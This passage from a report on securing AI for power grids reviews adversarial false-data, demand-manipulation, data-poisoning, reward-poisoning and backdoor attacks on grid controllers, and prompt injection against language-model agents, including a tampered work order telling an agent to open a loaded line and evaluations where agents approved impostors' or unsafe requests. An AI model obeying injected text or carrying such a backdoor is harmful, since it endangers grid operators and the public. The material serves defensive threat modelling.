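Timing matters even more for a controller, because each action affects the situations it faces later. The agent acts on the false readings, but the grid responds according to its true state. If a false reading makes the agent discharge a battery at noon, the battery will be empty at the evening peak, even if every later reading is correct. A well-timed attack on the congestion agent needs to falsify only two of the agent's 288 daily readings, so the attack would barely show in an average over the whole day.

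### Experiments on grid controllers

In 2021, researchers demonstrated these attacks on grid controllers that had not been trained to resist them. In *Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Topology Optimization*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2021) studied agents that choose how to connect the lines of a grid, and warned that small changes to the input can produce drastically different decisions. The agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward of each available action so that the agent can pick the best one. According to *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* by Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021), the attack required full access to the network's internal weights.

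Chen and colleagues dropped that requirement. Their attacker could see the agent's inputs and query the agent, but knew nothing about its design. They trained two RL agents, using the algorithms PPO and A2C, to regulate voltage on simulated grids with 6 and 39 buses. The agents set the output of generators and storage, and lost reward for wasted energy, overloaded lines and voltages outside the limits. The researchers compared them with a conventional controller that plans ahead using an approximate model of the grid. The attacker could change the normalised readings by up to 5%. The table gives average rewards over 200 tests on the 39-bus grid; values closer to zero are better.

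| Controller | No attack | Random noise | Adversarial perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, model-based | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| RL agent (A2C) | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |
| RL agent (PPO) | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |

The A2C agent matched the conventional controller until the attack began, so its ordinary performance did not reveal its vulnerability. Results varied widely between tests, with a standard deviation of 12.5 for the PPO agent under attack. That agent scored better with random noise than without it, so small differences in the table mean little. The drop under attack is much larger, and it also occurred with both agents on the 6-bus grid.

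The attacker could also target a particular line. On the 6-bus grid, false readings led the PPO agent to charge a battery during peak demand, which overloaded the chosen line for more than 8 hours in a 24-hour test. Finding a perturbation took less than half a second per step on average. The congestion agent acts every five minutes, so computing time would not limit an attacker.

In a separate test, Chen and colleagues trained a deep Q-network to reroute power by switching lines and splitting buses, in a simulator from the competition Learning to Run a Power Network. Average reward fell from 202 to 169 with random noise and to 42 under attack. The agent kept the grid running for an average of 18 steps without interference and 5 under attack. An agent that fails after 18 undisturbed steps is not representative of one that an operator would deploy. But Pan, Lee and Zhang (2021), in *Improving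 Robustness Of Reinforcement Learning For Power System Control With Adversarial Training*, found that several competition-winning agents were also vulnerable to attack.

A more serious objection is that changes within the 5% bound can still contradict one another and trigger bad-data detection, which Chen and colleagues assumed they would escape. In the triangle, 5% of each reading is 3, 1 and 4 MW. If the attacker lowers the first two and raises the third, the mismatch is 8 MW and the alarm goes off. A realistic attacker has to mislead the agent and satisfy the residual test with the same readings, which leaves fewer perturbations to choose from. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2023) took up this problem in *Physics-Constrained Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based SCOPF*, which includes physical constraints when assessing agents that look for the cheapest dispatch compatible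 with security rules such as N-1.

*Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Emergency Control* (Wan et al., 2022) extended the attacks to agents with a more urgent task, bringing a disturbed grid back to a stable state. The attacks worked both with and without inside knowledge of the agent.

A more recent study comes from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL). *Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Wide-Area Microgrid Control* (2025) examines a deep Q-network that keeps voltage and frequency stable in a simulated microgrid, a small grid that can run on its own. The researchers tampered with the agent's readings, commands and rewards, separately and in combination. They measured lost reward, deviations in voltage and frequency, and an overall stability index.

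Large false readings left the agent unable to observe the microgrid at all, but operators could detect them more easily. Subtle changes that depended on the state of the grid significantly degraded control and escaped conventional monitoring. Coordinated attacks on several channels had severe effects and briefly made voltage and frequency unstable. These findings support ranking a hidden overload above a loss of measurements in the threat model, and testing combinations of attacks as well as single ones.

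All these results come from simulations, so an operator can't use them to estimate how often an attack on a particular control room would succeed. But they are good evidence that an agent that performs well in ordinary operation, and even with random noise, can still fail against a deliberate attack.

### When every reading is true

An attacker can also change the grid itself rather than its data. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on RL agents, lists the agent's environment as a possible target, along with its observations, rewards, actions and policy. For a grid controller, the environment includes millions of customers' appliances. If someone switches on many of them at once, the measurements pass the residual test because the extra demand is real, as it would be with the refrigeration controllers mentioned earlier.

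*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulated an attacker who controls a large number of internet-connected air conditioners, water heaters and similar devices. Such an attacker does not need access to SCADA or knowledge of how the grid operates. In a small model of the western North American grid, a sudden 30% rise in demand caused every generator to disconnect. In a model of the Polish grid at its 2008 summer peak, a 1% rise, equivalent to about 210,000 air conditioners, started a cascade in which 263 lines failed and 86% of the load lost power. An attacker might also raise demand for money, since a 5% rise at peak hours increased the cost of generation by 20%, which could benefit the owner of expensive reserve plants.

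A year later, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, argued that these simulations had left out much of the equipment that protects a grid. The most important omission was under-frequency load shedding, which automatically disconnects selected customers when frequency falls too far, so that the generators can keep running. They added these protections to a model of a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 buses and got very different results:

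| Sudden change in demand | Air conditioners needed | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% rise (823 MW) | About 822,000 | Frequency fell from 60 to 59.875 hertz; no protection acted |
| 10% rise (8,227 MW) | More than 8 million | Load shedding disconnected 5% of demand; no further lines overloaded |
| 30% rise | About 24 million | Repeated load shedding; parts of the grid ran at different frequencies; no blackout |
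| 30% fall | About 24 million | A quarter of generation disconnected; frequency returned close to 60 hertz |

The earlier simulation also removed a line as soon as its flow exceeded its rating, whereas Huang and colleagues modelled relays that wait, and that disconnect a heavily overloaded line sooner than a lightly overloaded one. They were especially sceptical of the Polish result. The Texas grid keeps at least 2,700 MW in reserve in case two nuclear units fail together, while 1% of its peak demand was about 700 MW. They argued that if a 1% rise in demand could bring down most of a grid, the simulated grid probably did not satisfy the N-1 rule before the attack.

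Their reply makes a nationwide blackout from hacked appliances look much less likely, but some of its assumptions are optimistic. In the model, every protective device works as intended, and relays don't respond to current below twice a line's rating. A real line with a smaller overload could still sag into a tree. When the researchers raised demand and then cut it, frequency settled at about 61.7 hertz, just below the level at which generators disconnect immediately. But generators in the model also disconnect after 30 seconds above 61.6 hertz, so a longer disturbance could have had a worse result.

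Even when the protections work, some customers lose power. In the 10% case, load shedding cut off about 4,100 MW of demand to save the rest of the grid. An attacker who wants a visible outage might consider that a success.

### Large flexible loads

Huang and colleagues also assumed that the hacked devices were spread evenly across the grid, and left attacks concentrated in one area to future work. This assumption suits air conditioners better than data centres and other large computing sites. At 1 kilowatt per air conditioner, a 300 MW site draws as much power as 300,000 air conditioners, all at one point on the network and possibly controlled by one piece of software.

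Such sites increasingly adjust their consumption to help the grid, as in the trial by National Grid and Emerald AI, but this gives attackers another route. A false signal, or an intruder in the scheduling software, could make several sites cut or restore their demand at the same time. Huang and colleagues expected that automating such programmes would give attackers more opportunities.

The reserves that protect frequency do not necessarily protect nearby lines. Three 300 MW sites switching on together would add 900 MW, well within the 2,700 MW that Texas keeps in reserve, but the added demand could still overload a line near one of the sites. Suppose a site near the example line draws another 100 MW, and 30 MW of that flows through the line. The flow rises from 90 to 120 MW, and the 15-minute allowance begins even though no equipment has failed. If the neighbouring line then fails, the flow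 rises by another 30 MW to 150 MW. The N-1 rule left room for either event but not both. *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks* describes methods for choosing generator settings in advance so that an attack overloads no line, or causes only overloads that operators can clear quickly.

Learned models make the problem harder. A forecaster trained on past demand relies on customers responding to weather and the time of day as they did before, and an attacker who controls their equipment can change that pattern. An attacker might also use real demand to create an adversarial perturbation. Changing consumption at a few sites would shift the flows on nearby lines by a few megawatts each, perhaps enough to change the agent's decision. The attacker could not adjust each reading independently, because physics determines how the flows change together. But because the readings would be true, they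 would agree with one another, and the residual test could not expose the attack. Soltan and colleagues and Huang and colleagues studied conventionally controlled grids, so their results do not show how well such an attack would work against a learned controller.

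## Attacks through training data, suppliers and language-model assistants

False readings and manipulated demand reach a controller while it is running. Attackers can also tamper with the model before it is installed, or send it a document that it treats as instructions. Every meter may be accurate during these attacks, in which case the residual test gives no warning.

### From data collection to update

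The congestion agent's designers set up its simulator using an archive of past flows and outages, so anyone who can edit the archive can influence what the agent learns. The simulator calculates a reward after each action during training, and an attacker could also alter the reward code. If the designers save time by starting from a model that another company has trained, they inherit any tampering it contains. An engineer then copies the finished model file to the control centre and connects it to data feeds and command channels. An intruder there could swap the file for another. Even months later, an attacker gets another chance whenever the supplier sends an update or the operator retrains the agent on newer data.

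### Poisoned records and rewards

Data poisoning means tampering with training data or rewards so that the trained model misbehaves. *Data Poisoning* (2024), a review of the threat to power grids, describes experiments in which Liang and colleagues altered past demand, past temperatures, or both. All three kinds of tampering made load forecasts worse, even with detectors in place. In *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, Agah (2025) studied poisoning of neural networks that quickly approximate the cheapest safe dispatch of generation.

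In the threat model for the congestion agent, an attacker at the supplier can alter 1% of the training records, which is 1,051 of the 105,120 five-minute readings in a year. If the example line's neighbour was out of service for three days that year, only 864 records cover the situation that matters most, and the attacker could rewrite all of them to show the example line safely within its rating. Altering 1% of the records at random would do little.

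Utilities sometimes train a shared model without collecting customers' data in one place. In this method, called federated learning, each participant trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. *Federated Learning for Smart Grid* (2024), a survey, describes attackers who scale up their changes. If the server takes a simple average of changes from 100 participants, a corrupted participant that multiplies its change by 100 has as much influence as all 100 normally have together. Other attackers make only slight changes to avoid detection, or split a hidden trigger among several participants.

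In reinforcement learning, an attacker can also tamper with the reward. Suppose the congestion agent earns 10 points for clearing an overload, loses 2 for the cost of moving generation, and gets 0 for doing nothing. If an attacker cuts the 10 points to 1, clearing the overload loses a net 1 point, and the agent learns to leave it alone. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019) showed that changing only the rewards in a stored training set can force a learner towards a policy the attacker chose. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a study of wireless networks, the simulated attacker waits until the agent is doing well and then shrinks its rewards or reverses their sign, so that the agent learns to avoid good actions. Neither result comes from an energy system, but the learning methods are general.

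### Backdoors

A poisoned model may perform badly all the time, which gives the operator a chance to notice. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

For example, someone at the supplier could train the congestion agent to ignore the example line whenever two chosen readings end in .37. With 110 MW on the line, an attacker at the substation would then need to change each reading by less than 1 MW, whereas hiding the same overload with false data took a change of 25 MW. The readings still show the overload and pass the residual test, but the agent does nothing. This particular trigger would work only on an agent that uses raw measurements, because state estimation would alter the last digits.

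*Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization* (Bai, Wang and Li, 2022) describes an early backdoor attack on power systems, which targeted models that locate faulty lines on a simulated 68-bus grid. The models were vulnerable even though the trigger had to obey the grid's physical constraints.

*Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jean and Kuniyilh, 2026) describes an attack on a model that detects voltage faults on a simulated 123-bus distribution network. Small, automatically generated disturbances, which served as the trigger, were added to between 10% and 40% of the training data. On clean data, the backdoored model was 84% accurate, against 87% for a model without the backdoor. When the trigger was present, the backdoored model tended to classify faults as normal operation, and the attack became more effective as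 the poisoned share rose.

Even the lowest share, 10%, is ten times what the congestion agent's threat model allows, and the attacker in this experiment also took part in training the model. A careful attacker may need less poisoned data. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) reports that earlier researchers achieved high success with far fewer poisoned samples by choosing only the situations that most influence an RL agent's learning. Most of that work used video games or simplified control tasks, though the 2026 study demonstrated a backdoor on a real wheeled robot. In *UNIDOOR* (2025), activating the backdoor made agents fail every time on standard exercises such as balancing a pole on a cart. On one task, the average score fell from 238 to −859, far below the score of an agent acting at random. This literature contains no comparable experiment on a real grid controller.

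*Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes GridTroj, a backdoor that also makes forecasts a target, including those of solar output and other distributed resources. GridTroj looks for the false forecast that would do the most damage once dispatch software acts on it, whereas earlier methods tried to make the forecast match a simple false pattern. It builds the false forecast from real days that were costly to operate. GridTroj caused larger operating losses than an earlier attack whose false pattern strayed further from normal, so an operator who watches only for unusual-looking forecasts could miss it.

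### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

An accuracy test checks a model's answers on data that the developers set aside, so it activates a backdoor only if that data contains the trigger. If a trigger occurs by chance in one reading in a million, a test with 10,000 readings has about a 1% chance of including it. Even then, one wrong answer would lower measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. A larger test of the same kind helps little, because the attacker can choose a rarer trigger.

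Jean and Kuniyilh found the three-point accuracy gap by comparing the backdoored model with a clean one. A utility that buys a model usually gets only one version, so the gap wouldn't warn it of a backdoor. It would see 84% accuracy and have no reason to expect 87%.

The attacker has to deliver the backdoor's trigger, unless it is something that happens anyway, such as a date or a particular outage. Securing measurements therefore gives some protection against a backdoor that is already in place. Someone at a supplier can also plant a backdoor for an intruder at a substation to trigger, which neither could do alone.

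### Suppliers and remote updates

Few utilities train their AI models entirely themselves. Choi and colleagues describe how developers pre-train large models and share them with customers, who customise and deploy them with little effort. This makes AI affordable for a small utility, but the utility never sees most of the training. Customising a model adapts it to local data and is not designed to remove a backdoor.

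Suppliers also put AI inside equipment that utilities buy for other reasons. CISA and its partners note that some OT devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection. The supplier may then run the model in its own cloud, where the operator cannot inspect it, and update it remotely. The supplier may also keep operational data for training. CISA warns that a trained model can retain traces of measurements long after the measurements would have lost their value.

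An update deserves as much suspicion as the original delivery. A tester may have examined version 1 of the congestion agent for months, but none of that evidence covers version 2 if the supplier changed the weights, the numbers that determine a neural network's behaviour. Refusing updates is a poor solution, because some fix security flaws.

### One platform, many devices

A supplier's cloud service may control home batteries, car chargers or solar inverters at thousands of addresses. One battery with an output of 5 kilowatts (kW) has a negligible effect on a national grid, but 100,000 of them can supply 500 megawatts (MW). If all of them are charging at 5 kW and a false command makes them discharge at 5 kW, the balance between supply and demand shifts by 10 kW per battery, or 1,000 MW in total.

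In the appliance attacks described earlier, the attacker had to take over hundreds of thousands of devices. Here, one stolen administrator account or tampered update could be enough, because the platform is designed to send commands to every device at once. A scheduling model with a backdoor could do the same without an intruder sending any commands.

A large grid would probably survive a 500 MW step. Texas holds 2,700 MW in reserve, which matches the combined power of 540,000 such batteries. Local equipment has less margin. If 40 homes share a transformer rated at 150 kW, their batteries alone can push 200 kW through it. Attackers can also cause trouble without changing total output much. *Adam-based Augmented Random Search for Control Policies* (2022) describes a controller trained to counter the voltage oscillations and imbalances that occur when an attacker chooses bad settings for smart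 inverters.

The platform can also report false data about its devices. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) tested this on a simulated 123-bus network with 26 solar systems. Solar owners asked permission to export more power, and a safety checker simulated each request to see whether voltage would stay within limits and ran the usual bad-data tests. Without an attack, the checker would have rejected 99% of the unsafe requests in the test set. When the attacker controlled all the data from the vendor's cloud, the checker approved 95% of them.

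The falsifications were small, and in a typical case the largest change to any reported voltage was about 0.5%. They worked because a distribution network has few spare measurements, so almost nothing contradicted what the cloud reported about each solar system. An attacker who controlled only the data of the group making the request got 39% of unsafe requests approved. The platform's size thus gave the attacker more devices and also removed the readings that might have exposed the fraud. Xia also cites a 2025 study that disclosed 46 vulnerabilities in the inverters and cloud platforms of three major vendors, some of which could have let an attacker take over whole fleets.

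### When data carries instructions

A language-model assistant reads logs, tickets, manuals and outage requests, any of which can contain a sentence that the assistant could treat as an instruction. A forecasting model, by contrast, treats all its inputs as numbers, so a false input can only produce a bad forecast.

This attack is called prompt injection. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker types the instruction to the model, from indirect injection, in which the model retrieves a document, email or database record that contains the instruction. Both work because the model receives its legitimate instructions and the untrusted text together and cannot reliably distinguish which has authority. If the model can use software tools, the injected text may change which tool it selects, the values it enters, or how it interprets the result.

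*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a tampered work order containing an instruction for an agent to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. The resulting command passes a format check because it is correctly formatted and names a real line, but opening that line could overload others or cut off part of the network. Vendor documents, equipment descriptions and alarm notes could carry the same instruction.

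### What evaluations have found

Direct evidence about such agents is recent and comes from simulations. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) is the most severe test, though it concerns a nuclear power plant rather than a grid. Five language-model agents with different roles ran a simulated control room while an attacker sent up to ten messages, adapting them to the agents' responses. The attacker could pose as a regulator, a manager or a vendor issuing an advisory, or speak through a compromised auxiliary agent. An attack succeeded if the plant lost one of six critical safety functions. The simulator determined this, so nobody had to judge the agents' text.

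Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attacks against teams built on four models. Between 8.7% and 12.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. No attack succeeded against all four models, but a third succeeded against at least one. For two of the models, the researchers also generated new attacks and tested ten guardrails, such as requiring two agents to agree on important actions.

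| Share of attacks that succeeded | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed attacks | 11.4% | 8.7% |
| Fresh attacks, no optional guardrails | 27.1% | 36.4% |
| Fresh attacks, all ten guardrails | 20.2% | 38.5% |

The model that did better against recorded attacks did worse against fresh ones, so a utility should not choose a model by its results on a fixed list of known attacks. The slight rise for Claude Haiku with guardrails could be chance. But the models did behave differently in the logs, where the safety adviser agent approved many requests from impostors when it ran on Claude Haiku and vetoed the same requests when it ran on GPT-5.4 mini. These are small models, and the plant is a simplified text simulation, so the percentages are weak evidence of how the models would perform in a real control room.

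Xia's solar experiment, run in November 2026, also had three newer language models decide whether to approve the requests. They could check the vendor's data against independent smart meters. In the main tests with false data, none of the models caused a violation. Xia then added a note, supposedly from the company representing the solar owners, which said that verification was not required. Each model received 29 unsafe requests with this note. Claude Haiku 5.5 approved two without reading a meter, Sonnet 5.5 approved one after reading meters in the wrong places, and Opus 5.5 approved none. These results are encouraging, but the attack was crude because the note was fixed text that the attacker could not revise after a refusal.

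*PISmith* (2026) tested a more persistent attacker than Xia's, though outside the energy sector. It used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model on general agent benchmarks. On one of them, the attacks succeeded in 95% of cases against GPT-5 nano, a small model with built-in defences against prompt injection. In the grid literature, Rafy reports that 84% of proposals under attack were unsafe, but this does not show how vulnerable language models are, because he set the rate himself to test a safety checker and did not use a language model.

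Published evidence on AI agents for power grids is limited. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems* (2026) notes that few researchers have documented such agents well enough for others to judge their readiness, and that the largest published systems handled grids of only 100 to 200 buses. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) announced Stormbreaker, a testbed for these agents, but gave no results.

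### Advisers and agents with credentials

The harm an injected instruction can do depends on the model's accounts and permissions. An assistant that only writes advice needs a person to act on it, but an agent with credentials for the control system can act before anyone reads its reasoning. In Rafy's design, the agent has no credentials for equipment. It proposes a command, and a separate program decides whether to send it.

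Human approval offers less protection when there is a lot to review. The outage-review agents in California check over 500 requests a night. At five minutes each, a person would need about 42 hours to check 500, so the human reviewers have to rely on the agents' flags. If a hidden instruction suppresses a flag, the reviewers see nothing unusual. An injected recommendation to open a breaker is easier to catch because the operator at least sees it.

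Read access can also be dangerous if the assistant can send messages. An injected instruction could make it email network diagrams or protection settings to an outsider. CISA lists such engineering data among the information that attackers value most, partly because it stays useful for years.

### Are only the inputs at risk?

Researchers who study attacks on controllers often assume that the model file, the rewards and the command channel are secure, and examine only false inputs. This assumption is sensible because an operator can protect one model file far more thoroughly than measurements from hundreds of substations. It also keeps experiments simple.

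It does not fit the incidents described earlier, in which attackers copied industrial controllers' files and stopped a turbine without misleading any model. A model file on the same network would not obviously be harder to replace. The survey by Wu and colleagues and the microgrid study also treat the agent's rewards and actions as targets.

Rewards are reasonably safe if the designers train the agent once, in a simulator on an isolated computer. They are much less safe if the agent keeps learning in operation, because its reward then depends on field measurements, such as whether the overload disappeared, and an attacker who falsifies those measurements also changes the reward. An operator should therefore treat each of these channels as exposed until someone has shown how it is protected.

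### Controls for each route

| Route | Main control | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Provenance records: where each item came from and who changed it | False data from a legitimate source |
| Rewards and retraining | Isolated training computers, reviewed reward code, human approval before a new model goes live | Tampering by someone on the training team |
| Model files and updates | Digital signatures, checked before installation and at every start | Tampering before the supplier signs |
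| Pre-trained parts | A software bill of materials and details of the model's origin | A backdoor in a listed component |
| Vendor clouds and fleets | Operation without the cloud, limits stored in each device, updates in small batches | Harmful commands within the limits |
| Text for language models | Least privilege: only the data and tools the task needs | Misleading advice to a person |

Provenance is most useful when it helps people choose which records to check. Nobody can review 105,120 records by hand, but an engineer could compare the 864 from the neighbouring line's outage with an independent log. In isolated retraining, new data enters a separate environment, where staff test the resulting model before it replaces the old one. The drawback is that the agent adapts more slowly when the grid changes.

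A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. It stops an intruder in the control centre from swapping the model, but if an attacker has entered the supplier's training system, the supplier will unknowingly sign a poisoned model. Releasing an update to 1,000 of 100,000 batteries first limits that risk, because at 5 kW each, those batteries can shift 5 MW instead of 500 MW. A backdoor that waits for a later trigger would still pass this trial.

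A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a product, so when a component proves unsafe, an operator can quickly check whether the product uses it. CISA advises operators to request an SBOM and to ask where the supplier hosts its models. The minimum contents of an SBOM are the same for AI as for other software, so an operator needs to ask about training data separately. CISA also recommends that suppliers warn customers when they find signs that an AI product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

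When data must leave the control network, CISA prefers that the operator push it out, so that the AI system never needs a standing connection into the network. CISA also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Under least privilege, an outage assistant could read requests and write flags but not approve an outage or send email. The congestion agent's account would also be limited, giving it access only to the generators, battery and breakers it needs.

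Finally, CISA wants contracts to state when AI features can be switched off and to give the operator control of the switch. If the switch exists only as a setting in the vendor's cloud, an intruder there can disable it or turn the AI features back on. A battery owner or grid operator therefore needs a way to cut the connection locally and leave the device running on fixed settings.

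## Setting a robustness requirement that can be tested

A threat model describes the attacker, but engineers still have to decide how well the congestion agent must withstand that attacker. They must then write the requirement so that a test can show whether the agent meets it. "The agent shall be robust against cyberattacks" is too vague for that. If a tester overloads the example line, the supplier can reply that the attack was unrealistic or the overload was brief, and nobody can settle the argument from the wording.

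A testable requirement has this general form:

> For every attack in a stated set, either the grid stays within stated physical limits, or control passes to the fallback within a stated time and the loss stays below a stated amount.

The fallback is the non-AI automation or manual procedure that takes over when operators no longer trust the AI. The agent fails if even one attack in the set breaks the limits and the fallback doesn't contain it.

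### Who sets each part

The requirement also has to state the operating conditions, because the harm from a false reading depends on when it occurs. The numbers here are illustrative.

| Part | Entry for the congestion agent | Who should set it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack set | Two of the six flow readings, changed by any amount at any time | Security staff and grid engineers together |
| Operating conditions | Every hour of the past year, with any one line out of service | Grid planners |
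| Physical limits | Example line never above 120 MW, and above 100 MW for less than 15 minutes in any hour | The line's owner and its protection engineers |
| Time to fallback | 6 minutes from the start of the overload | Control-room operators, who have to take over |
| Loss | 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity that customers did not receive | Senior management, within any limits the law sets |

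The supplier can advise on what is achievable but should not choose the numbers, because it has a reason to prefer ones its product already meets. The numbers should also be set before the assessment. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC include this requirement in the December 2025 draft of their standard on statistical tests of neural networks (24029-3), *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025). The draft also requires each organisation to justify its thresholds in writing, but lets it choose the values.

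A requirement for behavior under attack also needs a matching requirement for normal operation. An agent that hands control to the human operators at every reading would satisfy the general form of the attack requirement but be useless. The operator might therefore also require that, when there is no attack, the agent clear 95% of overloads and hand over control unnecessarily no more than once a month.

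### Why the limits should be physical

In *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems*, Xie criticises studies that judge AI by accuracy or cost savings without working out how its errors affect voltage, frequency or reserves. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, because the reward is already a single number and researchers naturally average it.

Suppose a buyer tests two agents for 100 simulated days. The first scores 100 on 99 of them and 0 on the day it lets a cascade black out the area, so its average is 99. The second runs the grid more cautiously and scores 97 every day. A buyer who compares averages will choose the first agent. A buyer who sets a limit of 100 MWh on undelivered electricity, which engineers call unserved energy, would reject that agent because of the blackout.

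A score can also improve under attack. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) tested a congestion agent on a simulated 14-bus grid, with attackers who could alter what the agent read but not the grid. When one attacker shifted the readings by up to 10% at every step, the agent's reward per action rose to more than 120% of its undisturbed level. Total reward hardly changed, so the agent was probably acting less often. That may have been harmless here, but when an agent's job is to relieve overloads, fewer actions could also mean that it is missing some overloads.

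Physical limits avoid these problems, and the operator can apply the same limits to a learned agent, a conventional program or a person. Limits on overloads, voltage and unserved energy cover most of the damage the congestion agent can do. Overloads need a limit on both size and duration, because the harm comes from heat, which builds up over time. Voltage needs an upper and a lower limit. Unserved energy is the power cut off multiplied by the length of the outage, so losing 50 MW for two hours is 100 MWh.

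Even a requirement based on physical limits needs careful wording. If it allowed 15 minutes for each separate overload, an attacker could hold the line above 100 MW for 14 minutes, let it drop for one minute, and start again. The conductor would hardly cool in that minute. The limit in the table therefore applies to the total overload minutes in any hour.

### What a 10% error costs

If an attacker can understate the readings by up to 10%, the true flow could be as high as 111 MW (100 divided by 0.9) when the display shows 100 MW. The agent would take no action, because the line appears to be just within its continuous rating. The line can carry 111 MW for 15 minutes.

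One way to meet the requirement is to keep a margin. If the agent treats a displayed 90 MW as its limit, the true flow can't exceed 100 MW, but 10 MW of capacity goes unused whenever the readings are accurate. The N-1 limit needs the same correction. If the operator already limits the line to 90 MW in case a neighbouring line fails, the agent would have to keep the displayed flow at or below 81 MW.

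The alternative is to keep using the full 100 MW and correct any hidden overload in time. Detection, handover and correction must then take less than 15 minutes in total, counted from when the true flow passes 100 MW, not from the first alarm. If detecting the false reading takes 4 minutes, handing over takes 2 and moving generation takes 6, the total is 12 minutes, which leaves 3 spare. But if the detector only runs with the agent's five-minute readings and waits for a second suspicious reading to avoid false alarms, detection alone can take 10 minutes and bring the total to 18, so the detector has to run more often than the agent.

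This second choice works only if someone can detect a 10% error. Tjhay and colleagues took their 10% limit from Zheng and colleagues, who reported that state estimation could not detect changes up to that size. If that is true of an operator's own grid, state estimation will not detect the error, and the operator needs an independent source such as a temperature or sag sensor on the line. The error must also be small enough to leave the operator time to respond. A line displayed at 100 MW could be carrying 120 MW if the reading is 16.7% too low. With any larger error, the line may be above its 15-minute rating from the start.

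Whether a margin or faster detection is cheaper depends on how often the line is full. Suppose replacing power that the line can't carry costs an extra $30 per MWh, and the line is full for 500 hours a year. A 10 MW margin then costs 10 × 500 × 30 = $150,000 a year. If an extra sensor, a faster detector and staff training cost $90,000 a year, detection is cheaper, and it stays cheaper as long as the line is full for more than 300 hours a year. One detector may also protect several lines, while every line that an attacker could target needs its own margin. But a margin works even if nobody notices the attack, whereas a detector that fails leaves the line overloaded.

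The two work better together. Suppose the detector reliably catches errors above 4%. Smaller errors could last for weeks, so the agent keeps a 4 MW margin for them, at $60,000 a year, and relies on the time budget for larger ones. The detector brings the total cost to $150,000, the same as the full margin. But the combination also covers the reading of 85 MW on a line carrying 110 MW, a 23% error that a 10% margin would not have covered.

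### How large the attack set should be

How far an attacker can change a reading without triggering bad-data detection depends on which other readings they can change, so no single percentage describes it. In the triangle of lines discussed earlier, an attacker who changed only the 80 MW reading could lower it by about 4 MW without detection, while one who changed two readings in step could lower it by any amount. A requirement that assumed changes of up to 10% would overstate what the first attacker could do undetected and understate what the second could do.

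A better definition of the set is any change to the attacker's meters that passes the operator's own test. Engineers can then calculate, for each group of meters, how far an attacker could lower the displayed flow on each line. They may find that two matched readings can hide any overload on the example line. In that case, no agent that relies on those readings will meet the requirement until the operator secures another meter or adds a sensor, which is cheaper to learn before buying the agent.

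The threat model should set the number of meters the attacker controls, which in the example is two of the six around the line. If nobody knows which two, there are 15 pairs to test. A network with 200 meters has 19,900 pairs, which is still manageable for a computer. The number should depend on what the intruder can access, not on where the meters are. If one stolen password opens three substations, the attacker controls the meters in all three. Testers can also keep adding meters until the agent fails and report that number, so they don't have to agree first on whether two or three is realistic.

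Consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering, a method from Idaho National Laboratory, starts from the assumption that a skilled and determined attacker will get in. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) also assumes that the attacker has every credential, knowledge of the equipment and ample resources. A team using the method first decides which physical events the organisation could not tolerate. It then maps the systems behind each event, works out what an attacker would need to know and access, and looks for a change in engineering or procedure that would prevent a cyberattack from causing the event. If no such change exists, the team turns to detection.

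To rank the events, the team rates each as 0, 1, 3 or 5 on six criteria and multiplies each rating by a weight. In Freeman and colleagues' example for electricity, losing less than 300 MW of customers' demand rates low and losing more than 1,500 MW rates high. An outage of less than a day rates low, and one of five days or more rates high. With their weights, a hidden overload that cuts off 50 MW for two hours might score 18 of 70 points, because it rates low on everything except safety, where a risk to the public counts as medium. A tampered update that does the same on ten grids might score 40, mostly because so many systems need repair at once.

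A disaster can go unnoticed in a weighted sum, just as it can in an average reward. With the same weights, an event that killed someone but did no other damage would score 10, below the two-hour outage. Operators should therefore set a separate safety limit.

Unlimited access is the right assumption for deciding how much loss the organisation can bear, and for designing relays and manual procedures that work without the agent. The test of the agent itself needs a limited attack set because, as argued earlier, no agent can pass against an attacker who controls every input, so failing such a test would reveal nothing about the agent's robustness.

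### Bounds borrowed from image recognition

Most research on robustness concerns images, as Tjhay and colleagues note. In a typical test, the attacker may change every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. Studies of grid controllers often use the same kind of limit. According to *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026), the set of allowed attacks typically has a limit on either the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single input, or the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

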